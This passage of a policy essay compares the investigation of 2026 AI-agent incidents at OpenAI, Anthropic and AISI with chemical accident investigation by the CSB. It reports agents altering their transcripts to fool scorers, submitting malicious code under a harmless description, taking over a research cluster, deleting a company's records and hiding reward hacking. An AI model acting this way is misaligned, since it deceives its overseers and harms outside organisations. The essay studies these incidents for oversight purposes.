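To test this, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a larger set of such exercises. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for the midway copy. This is close to the ablation METR asked for, except that the researchers added training instead of removing it. But the test appears to compare one retrained model with one original, so normal variation between runs could account for some of the difference. The new exercises were also broader than the ones Anthropic had left out, so the result doesn't show how much the original decision mattered.

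Even so, this is the best example from 2026 of an inquiry that started with "misalignment" and identified something managers can correct. An investigator would ask who chose between the two versions, and what Anthropic's rules required when alignment scores dropped slightly, possibly by chance. The decision looked reasonable at the time, but a rule that counted uncertain evidence of harm against a release, rather than requiring proof, could have changed it. Anthropic now says it won't accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

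Gaps in testing before release may also be a root cause. Anthropic had never given its models a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being simulated and real and could not be solved within the rules, so its tests did not show how Mythos 5 would behave in one. It has since added such an exercise. OpenAI's review suggests a comparable failure in training, where the company rewarded results without reliably checking how agents had obtained them. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable.

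### Can investigators trust the transcripts?

Nearly all of these findings depend on transcripts, and some of the agents altered theirs. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the transcripts METR received came from a different log. Neither organisation explains the difference, and an investigator should resolve it before relying on any single transcript.

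METR's three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, although they noticed no case of this.

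Ordinary errors were a more visible problem. One AI reader missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, one reader did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. METR asked a second reader to review the case, and it said that the first might have overstated how worrying the case was.

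Small changes in a question can also change the answer. METR's main search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure near 50%. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders, and it advises more caution about absolute rates than about comparisons between conditions. The finding that Mythos 5 ignored added signs that its situation was real is therefore more reliable than any single percentage in Anthropic's study.

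Written reasoning remains valuable evidence. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, and METR searched for agents that falsified their reasoning to fool the scorer but found none. A frank account can still be incomplete or wrong, as Anthropic discovered after July. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which some models learned to hide reward hacking after developers penalised them for writing about it. A lab that trains its models to write more acceptable reasoning may therefore destroy its best evidence for the next investigation. Anthropic expects the difficulty to grow as models get better at recognising tests.

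The best way to check what a model writes is to change its situation and compare its writing with what it does. Anthropic could do this, but OpenAI had cut off access to the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Until OpenAI lets someone run that model, the explanation of why those agents acted as they did will depend mainly on what they wrote.

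## Who should investigate, and who must be told?

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from organisations that helped cause them. AISI investigated its own test, OpenAI investigated its own agents, and Anthropic did its July review with Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests. The people involved are well placed to investigate first because they know the system and can start within hours. But their own decisions may be among the causes, and outsiders can't tell what they left out. The CSB therefore does its own investigations of some of the worst chemical accidents in the United States.

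### How the CSB is built

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and the board began work in 1998. The president appoints up to five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The board is separate from OSHA and EPA, the agencies that regulate chemical plants, so it can ask whether their rules or inspections contributed to an accident.

Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board can enter a plant, demand documents and written answers, and subpoena witnesses (order them to testify). A company can still resist for years. After the Macondo blowout in 2010, the drilling company Transocean refused to comply with some of the board's subpoenas, and a federal appeals court did not rule in the board's favour until 2014.

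The board makes recommendations but can't fine anyone or write regulations. Companies are free to reject its recommendations. OSHA and EPA can reject them too, but by law they must reply within 180 days. The board is weaker because it can't punish anyone, but witnesses also have less to fear from its investigators.

The law also keeps the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations out of any lawsuit for damages over the accident. Without that rule, companies would have a financial reason to dispute the wording of the board's reports. The protection is fairly narrow, because injured workers can still sue and can obtain much of the same evidence through the courts.

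The board still depends on politicians for its money. Its budget is about $14 million a year, and in 2025 the White House proposed closing it.

### Three investigations of Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a vent stack that opened straight into the air, and the vapour exploded. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit.

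BP investigated first. In August 2005 the CSB urged the company to set up an independent panel as well, and BP chose James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to lead it. The CSB's own investigation took two years.

| Investigation | Published | Who set its scope | What it named |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Interim report May 2005, final report December 2005 | BP | At first, managers and operators who did not follow the start-up procedure; later also low trust, unclear responsibilities, weak awareness of hazards and poor communication between workers and managers |
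| Baker panel | January 2007 | BP | Weak leadership on process safety at all five of BP's US refineries, and too much reliance on injury rates |
| CSB | March 2007 | The CSB | Failings at every level of BP, including cost-cutting by senior executives and weak oversight by the board of directors; too few thorough inspections by OSHA |

BP and the CSB largely agreed about what happened in the tower but disagreed about how far up the company the causes went. BP's final report went well beyond the operators' mistakes but concentrated on how the refinery was run. The CSB traced the refinery's poor condition to BP's senior executives, who had sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% for 2005. BP said it strongly disagreed with some of the board's findings. The Baker panel criticised how BP allocated resources but did not find enough information to conclude whether the company had deliberately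 withheld money from safety.

Independence doesn't explain all of these differences. The CSB had more time than BP's team and could build on BP's report. The Baker panel is a more useful comparison. Its members were also outsiders, but BP's terms did not ask them to determine what caused the explosion. Only the CSB was both independent of BP and free to choose what to examine, and its investigation went furthest up the company and also covered the regulator.

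### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

AI has no equivalent of the CSB, so outsiders can investigate a lab only if it invites them. The Decoder reported that in late July 2026 METR called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least to review the investigations. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started investigating that evening.

OpenAI planned for two days on site and later invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. It set the investigation to cover 26 June, when by its account agents first gained administrator rights over the package service, to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off. Those dates were sensible for a study of the attack itself, but they left out the warning signs in May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July.

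The alert of 27 June and the restart of testing on 7 July fell within the period, but METR couldn't examine those decisions either, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore study the attack but not the management, whereas the Baker panel could study BP's management but was not asked what had caused the explosion.

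The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI had asked for one of them to be added, on whether the nature of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and the impossible tasks were among the causes. But a company might also like an investigator to ask it because outsiders had written the test.

METR's investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, while the CSB interviewed about 370 people for its Texas City investigation. METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI supplied more data several times at METR's request. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary.

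OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. METR could describe the scope and terms in general, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning for intellectual property reasons, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. It also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the scope of METR's work.

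METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit, eventually to ten times the original. They could hardly have analysed so much material in six days without that help, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's tools even though it was unpaid.

### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The terms are broader than OpenAI's. The investigation will initially last eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access could let METR ask about Anthropic's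 decisions as well as the agents' behavior.

If the work began in September, the first eight weeks ended in November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. Its home page then featured the OpenAI investigation but no counterpart for Anthropic. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but nothing on the incidents, though the list is incomplete because it also omits the OpenAI investigation.

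Anthropic has since announced a wider arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which gives a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that METR may publish assessments of incidents as well as risks and practices. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can remove material in preset categories such as customer data, model architecture and confidential legal advice. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides what falls within the categories.

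These terms clearly improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on a different subject, shows how much removals can matter. It appeared three weeks after the October announcement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much wider power than the preset categories, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the removals were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

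A report on the incidents themselves may need fewer redactions, because a record of how an agent got a PyPI account is of little use to a competitor. Training records are more sensitive, but investigators need them to find out where the agent's behaviour came from.

### Does this count as independence?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

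Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published the October terms, but most of the argument still applies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners have their right to be there from the law, while METR has its right from a contract with Anthropic.

Staffing depends partly on money, and METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about five times the CSB's annual budget. That money also has to pay for much other work, but the shortage is probably of people with the right expertise, many of whom work or used to work at the labs. A strict rule against social ties would exclude some of the best-qualified investigators.

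In a footnote to the OpenAI report, METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies and knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. These considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing the report and about what OpenAI could remove, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The CSB faces less of this pressure because it doesn't need an invitation to investigate an accident.

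METR argues that such arrangements let outsiders examine the evidence while the company's own understanding is still changing. It published its findings 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, whereas the CSB took two years to report on Texas City. METR's work also changed the public account of what the agents were trying to achieve. METR wants to reduce the penalty for companies that share such information voluntarily, and calls the exercise a strong precedent.

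Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different things. METR's report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, and refusing the terms would have been worse. But the report can't show whether OpenAI's managers were at fault, and OpenAI shouldn't get credit for an independent investigation of matters it kept out of scope. Control over scope is probably the most important term. When material is removed, METR can at least describe the gap, but when a question is out of scope, nobody outside the company collects the evidence to answer it.

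One of METR's investigators at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, has argued for going further. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. AI evaluators lack the kind of accepted standards that auditors use to check a company's accounts. If the evidence stays private, the public has to rely on the evaluator's judgment, and other researchers can't use the evidence to develop such standards.

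Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

Government investigators would not always be independent either. AISI is a public body, but its decision to allow open internet access was a cause of its incident. Anyone investigating that incident would have to be independent of AISI, just as the CSB has to be independent of OSHA.

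### What lawyers do to an investigation

After a serious incident, a company often hires an outside law firm, which then hires the technical investigators. Using outside counsel can make the inquiry more independent of the managers involved. It also helps the company keep the findings confidential, because American law generally protects lawyer-client communications and work done to prepare for a lawsuit.

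The protection isn't certain. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a technical report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

Uncertainty about whether legal privilege will protect an investigation report may do more harm than either outcome. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often discourage technical investigators from putting recommendations in writing and restrict who may read the report. Sometimes even the company's own security staff, who would have to make the changes, don't get it.

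Anthropic can remove confidential legal advice, among other categories, from METR's publications. A lab could therefore keep much of its internal inquiry out of an otherwise open report by running the inquiry through a law firm. A rule like the CSB's, which keeps findings out of damages suits, would give labs less reason to do this.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators also need staff who feel able to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

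OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reports being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and says talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

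Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still share something that company policy forbids, and a company could enforce that policy more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot judge what happened without seeing the messages and the policy. METR published a critical review of OpenAI's internal monitoring later in October, so OpenAI had not stopped all outside scrutiny, but the review does not show why the three lost their jobs.

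Whatever the reason, other employees now have cause to be careful about what they tell an outside investigator. A subpoena would help, because an employee who must answer hasn't chosen to disclose anything. A voluntary investigation can partly solve the problem if the company states in writing what staff may discuss, as Anthropic's agreement with METR seems to do. California law protects certain safety employees of AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients.

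### Duties to report

The owner of an American chemical plant must notify the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) within eight hours of an accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes at least $1 million of property damage. The rules for AI developers are newer, give them more time to report, and mostly concern catastrophes.

| Rule | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline | Is an incident in internal testing covered? |
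|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In principle, but the thresholds exclude most of the 2026 incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours | Much as in California |
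| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Unsettled for a model that is not yet on the market |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. None of the 2026 incidents came close to these thresholds.

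The fourth kind requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents come closest to meeting this definition, because some of them altered their transcripts. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. Anthropic says its models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions, so its incidents probably fall outside the law, even though one agent deleted a real company's records.

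SB 53 applies to developers, so contractors like Irregular and government testers like AISI don't have to report under it. The public may not learn much from the reports, since the state keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act has a shorter reporting deadline than California's law but similar thresholds, and it was not in force during the summer of 2026.

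The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property as well as deaths. The voluntary code of practice gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. It also asks for a root-cause analysis and any relevant data on near misses, which makes it the closest of these rules to chemical practice.

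It is less clear how the Act applies to internal tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, but the Commission treats the developer's duties as covering a model's whole life from the start of its main training. If the exclusion applies, a developer doesn't have to report an attack by an unreleased research model. Under the Commission's reading, the developer might have to report it, at least if it later releases that model, but OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

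Federal law in the United States does not appear to impose a comparable duty. AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge does not oblige them to report incidents. Among the bills in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is mainly about government testing of advanced models. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, exempted some structured testing. Some exemption makes sense, because an agent that breaks into the test's own targets is doing what the testers asked. But the 2026 incidents all began in structured tests, so an exemption that still applied after an agent reached an outsider would exclude the events that prompted the debate. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

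The rules in California, New York and the EU require a developer to inform a public authority, but not the victim. Anthropic notified the affected organisations anyway. Data breach laws may require a victim to warn its own customers, which it can do only once it knows that an agent has been in its systems.

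## How do AI labs' postmortems compare with chemical accident reports?

Authorities can keep the reports they receive confidential, so other companies learn from an incident only if someone publishes an account of it. The chemical and software industries have different traditions for publishing these accounts, and AI labs have mostly followed the software industry's.

### What a chemical accident report contains

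The CSB's report on the La Porte release follows the board's usual structure. It begins with background on the plant, the equipment and the applicable standards, and then recounts the accident. The analysis covers one safety issue at a time, such as procedures or the design of the valve. The report then gives the findings, a statement of the cause, and recommendations, each addressed to a named organisation. A separate list of lessons is for companies not involved in the accident, and an appendix contains the AcciMap.

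The board names companies but generally identifies workers only by their jobs. For example, it reports that a foreman went to fetch a socket set and that LyondellBasell had no procedure for the work, but it doesn't name the foreman. A report can therefore avoid exposing individuals and still make clear which organisation decided what.

The CSB can complete only a few investigations this thorough each year. Other bodies collect shorter accounts of many more accidents. The EU's Major Accident Reporting System (eMARS), which the Joint Research Centre runs, covers serious accidents at hazardous sites. EU governments must submit an account within a year if an accident meets a threshold, such as one death or €2 million of damage at the site. The public version leaves out the company's name and the location, which makes it easier to be frank about causes.

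France's ARIA database, which an office of the environment ministry has run since 1992, is much broader. It records more than 50,000 events, including near misses and accidents on farms and at dams. Many entries are only a paragraph long, so ARIA is better for finding similar cases than for understanding any one of them.

### What pooling reveals

*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) pooled the CSB's short published summaries of American accidents that happened between March 2020 and January 2025 and that the CSB did not fully investigate. The paper counted 81 accidents, although its conclusion gives 83. Together the accidents killed 14 people, seriously injured 65 and caused $3.5 billion of property damage.

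For each accident, the researchers drew a causal chain and chose one of 18 factors as the primary one, meaning the factor that led directly to the accident. They recorded any others as secondary.

| What the researchers found | Accidents out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Primary factor: equipment in poor condition | 22 |
| Primary factor: human and organisational factors | 19 |
| Primary factor: operating procedures | 11 |
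| Happened during normal operation | 41 |
| Involved maintenance work | 34 |
| Happened outside the petroleum and chemical industries | 26 |

The maintenance figure is a good example of something readers can't learn from a single report. Plants presumably spend much less than 42% of their time on maintenance, so even a manager who has never had an accident has reason to take extra care during maintenance. The last row is also useful, because people who run paper mills and food factories may not think of them as chemical sites.

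The zeros in the study need more caution. The researchers never chose safety culture as a primary factor, and they found no accident in which weak regulation played any part. An earlier study by Bhusari and colleagues, which supplied most of the 18 categories, found that safety culture was one of the two most common factors. The two studies covered different accidents, but the source material may also explain the difference. A short summary of an accident that nobody fully investigated is unlikely to contain much evidence about managers or inspectors. The definition of a primary factor also favours causes close to the accident. Pooling reports can't recover causes that the reports left out, so a database of AI labs' postmortems would lack any causes missing from the postmortems themselves.

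Al-Douri and colleagues also tested a model of human error developed by others for nuclear power plant control rooms. It covered most of the human failures they studied but worked badly for a release of silicon tetrachloride in Charleston, Tennessee. A contractor there had opened a pipe in a way that broke the company's rules, and it was unclear whether the contractor or the company should have made sure that the pipe was clean and isolated. The model could represent either team but not the coordination between them. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access was a similar gap in coordination, so labs should not expect a borrowed model of individual error to explain it.

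AI's public incident databases rely heavily on press reports, but a pattern is still visible across the 2026 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Each describes agents that overstepped after getting stuck on a task that was impossible, had broken down or looked unsolvable because of a faulty prompt. A pattern across three organisations is suggestive at best, but none of them could have seen it from its own incident alone.

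The supply of American chemical accident reports is uncertain because Congress must vote each year to fund the CSB. A 2025 White House proposal would have closed the board by the end of September 2026, but Congress funded it for that fiscal year. If the board closed, companies might still have to report accidents to another agency, but nobody would be responsible for turning those notices into public summaries like the ones in this study.

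### The blameless postmortem

Software companies write a postmortem after a failure such as an outage. Google's engineers described the practice in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book about keeping large online services running. Their example covers the impact, the root causes, the trigger, how staff detected and fixed the fault, and a timeline. It also lists the actions to take, each with an owner, and has a heading for where the company was lucky. A chemical engineer would look for near misses under that heading.

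A postmortem is blameless if its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did what seemed right with the information they had. The writers then ask why a sensible person made the mistake. The Google book traces this approach to health care and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal and staff who fear punishment may hide them.

AI labs' first public postmortems were about faults in their products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. It soon withdrew the update and published a detailed review on 2 May. In the review, OpenAI acknowledged that it had made the wrong decision by releasing the update because test scores and trial users' reactions were good, even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

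Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. Anthropic explained each bug and said they took so long to find because its tests missed the decline users were noticing and the overlapping bugs produced a confusing mix of complaints. In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar review of its coding tool, Claude Code, and traced the complaints to three separate changes. One was a deliberate cut to how much the tool reasoned by default, which Anthropic reversed after users objected.

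The labs published these reviews within days or weeks, while the details were still useful to customers. They were candid about technical faults, and OpenAI admitted to overruling a warning. But OpenAI did not explain who made that decision or whether a release date influenced it. The published versions also omit the owner of each action, which Google's example includes.

Companies developed the postmortem format for failures they can usually reverse. OpenAI's flattering update affected its own users, and the flattery stopped when the company withdrew it. If an agent copies a stranger's data during a test, the lab can't undo that, and the stranger never agreed to use its product. The stranger therefore has more reason than a customer to ask why managers allowed the test.

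The CSB examines executives' decisions even though it doesn't punish individuals, so blamelessness doesn't explain these omissions. Protecting an engineer who typed the wrong command is reasonable. The custom becomes a problem only when a company also uses it to leave out decisions about schedules and staffing altogether.

### The 2026 reports side by side

The table below compares what the testers published about the 2026 incidents. Times are measured from the day each organisation recognised its incident. The Anthropic column combines the company's July, August and September reports.

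| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | First statement after 1 day, full report after 37 | First report after 6 days, a fuller one in September | 7 days |
| Full timeline | Yes for the agents, partial for staff | Partial | Partial |
| Earlier warnings | Three, without the reasons for the decisions | In training only | None in its main account |
| Barrier performance | Yes, with few figures | Yes, with replays | Yes, in words |
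| Organisational causes | Mostly left to a separate review | Some | One |
| Actions with owner and date | 34 actions, no owners or due dates | Many already done, no named owners | No owners or due dates |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood, on the agents only | METR, with no findings apparent by early December | METR, planned |
| Later corrections | Not listed | Several, only one marked on the original page | None in its main account |

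Speed is the labs' clearest advantage. The CSB took nearly two years to report on La Porte, and a lab may release several new models in that time. But early reports contained mistakes. In its first report, Anthropic missed an incident and took the models' statements about their beliefs too much at face value. Publishing in stages is a reasonable way to handle this, and the CSB also sometimes releases factual updates during an investigation. It works only if readers can tell which early claims the organisation has since withdrawn.

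**Timelines.** OpenAI ends its report with a table of 69 timed events, by far the most detailed chronology from any of the testers. Only five or six of the events are actions by OpenAI's staff or alerts from its alarms. The table omits what an internal team saw in May, the alert of 27 June and the restart of testing on 7 July, although OpenAI mentions all three earlier in the report. OpenAI describes the table's entries as the key technical events, which explains the selection. A chemical investigator would put the restart in the same timeline as the intrusion that followed it, so that readers could see that the restart and the agents' return to the internet were a day apart.

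Anthropic gives exact dates for its own search but only the month for some of the incidents. It partly compensates by releasing the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so others can check its analysis. AISI gives the dates of the agents' activity and describes its own response almost hour by hour. Its diagram of the most serious run, which Willison reproduces, can't show when AISI last considered whether open internet access was safe.

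Anthropic has disclosed earlier warning signs from its training, but not from the tests that went wrong. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as faulty rewards. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed flagged tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer.

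This is the closest any of the labs has come to describing production pressure, a common theme in chemical accident reports. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its incidents but hasn't proved it, and it doesn't explain why production outpaced the checks.

In a letter of 2 September, the Texas congressman Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs. He also asked whether outsiders or staff had warned the company of such an incident, and what rules determined when staff had to tell its leaders. Finally, he asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that its three incidents were the only ones. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. The CSB would put similar questions to a chemical company and, unlike a single member of Congress, could subpoena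 the answers.

**Barriers.** Anthropic's September report covers barriers best of the group, because Anthropic reran its monitors on the real transcripts and published the percentages. In its July report, Anthropic had only given an assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate that claim without the logs. The objection was fair, because the later figures showed that the filters would also have blocked the permitted parts of the test.

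OpenAI similarly reports that the tool that reviews its coding agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of false alarms. AISI describes its barriers in words, though it does admit how much it owed to outsiders' vigilance. Few organisations would volunteer such an admission, which is much like the "lucky" section of Google's example.

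**Organisational causes.** OpenAI leaves most organisational causes to its separate review, but it does acknowledge one organisational problem, that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. AISI admits that it failed to reconsider a risk quickly enough but does not explain why. According to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors. The two that Out-Law singles out, the disabled filters and the internet access without stated limits, are features of the test.

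OpenAI's plan contains 34 numbered actions, one of which, a tool for halting tests across the company, appears twice in slightly different words. None has a named owner or a due date, and the plan mixes finished work with work in development, so outsiders can't tell how much remains. Anthropic had already made many of its changes when it announced them, so due dates were less important. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board names a recipient for every recommendation, but it doesn't usually set deadlines either.

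Besides METR and Redwood, OpenAI used the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The report contains no separate statement from CrowdStrike, so readers have to trust OpenAI's account of what the firm confirmed.

Anthropic has corrected itself more openly than the other labs, but its corrections are not always on the page they apply to. Its July report carries one dated correction, about the name of an evaluation at OpenAI. It also still contains the judgement that the incidents were closer to an operational failure, which Anthropic revised in a different report in September. A short note at the top of the July page could direct readers to that revision.

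Irregular's account is not in the table because it covers only one of the cases in detail. It would also score poorly on actions, since it gives no dates or owners for the repairs.

A report can also meet most of these criteria and still withhold the evidence for its findings. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the real messages it had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's postmortem was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. For an investigator, the prompt is the most important omission because it would show exactly what OpenAI had told the agents about the limits of the test.

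### Would fuller reports do harm?

A detailed report might teach attackers how to repeat an intrusion, so it makes sense to wait until the software's owners have repaired a flaw before publishing, and to leave out working code where others may still be exposed. But most of what is missing from the 2026 reports concerns management. Attackers would gain little from the date of a meeting or the wording of an escalation rule, so security is a poor reason to withhold such details.

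The chemical industry has also argued over whether security justifies withholding details of an accident. In 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia killed two workers. Bayer tried to use a port security law to restrict what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board could publish. The head of Bayer's American business later admitted to Congress that the company had partly wanted to avoid a public debate about a highly toxic chemical at the site. The board published its report anyway in 2011. Security was a real concern at the plant, but the case shows why the company shouldn't decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

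The same question of who decides applies to trade secrets. By law, a company that wants the CSB to keep something confidential must show the board that publishing it would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position. OpenAI decided for itself what to remove from METR's report, and some of the removals were very small. For example, METR had to replace part of the name that one agent had chosen for itself, on grounds of intellectual property. There may have been a good reason, since a name can contain details of a run, but METR had no neutral body to ask.

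Companies also worry, justifiably, that a frank report will be used against them in court. A rule keeps the CSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but no equivalent rule covers a lab's own report. Until a legislature creates one, lawyers will have good reason to prefer vague wording about causes.

The hardest objection to answer is that demands for detail may discourage companies from disclosing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports and were criticised for the gaps in them, while Meta issued a short statement that left little to criticise. After its next incident, a lab might prefer Meta's approach.

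There is some evidence of the opposite effect. Casar's letter used OpenAI's technical report as a standard and asked Anthropic to publish one of comparable depth. It also asked for the results of Anthropic's experiments, many of which Anthropic published that month. Anthropic had already planned to release more, so the letter may not have been the reason. Still, OpenAI's disclosure gave outsiders something specific to ask of Anthropic. Such requests have little effect on a company that is willing to ignore them.

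Chemical regulators make reports compulsory so that an honest company is not at a disadvantage. eMARS also hides names, so companies risk less by being candid. Anonymity would be less useful for AI, because so few companies train the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one was involved. It might work for near misses, which are more numerous and less distinctive.

### What AI incident reporting still lacks

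Even full reports are hard to pool if their authors count and describe things differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing rules and proposals for AI incidents. It found inconsistent definitions and concluded that the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements was a significant gap. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

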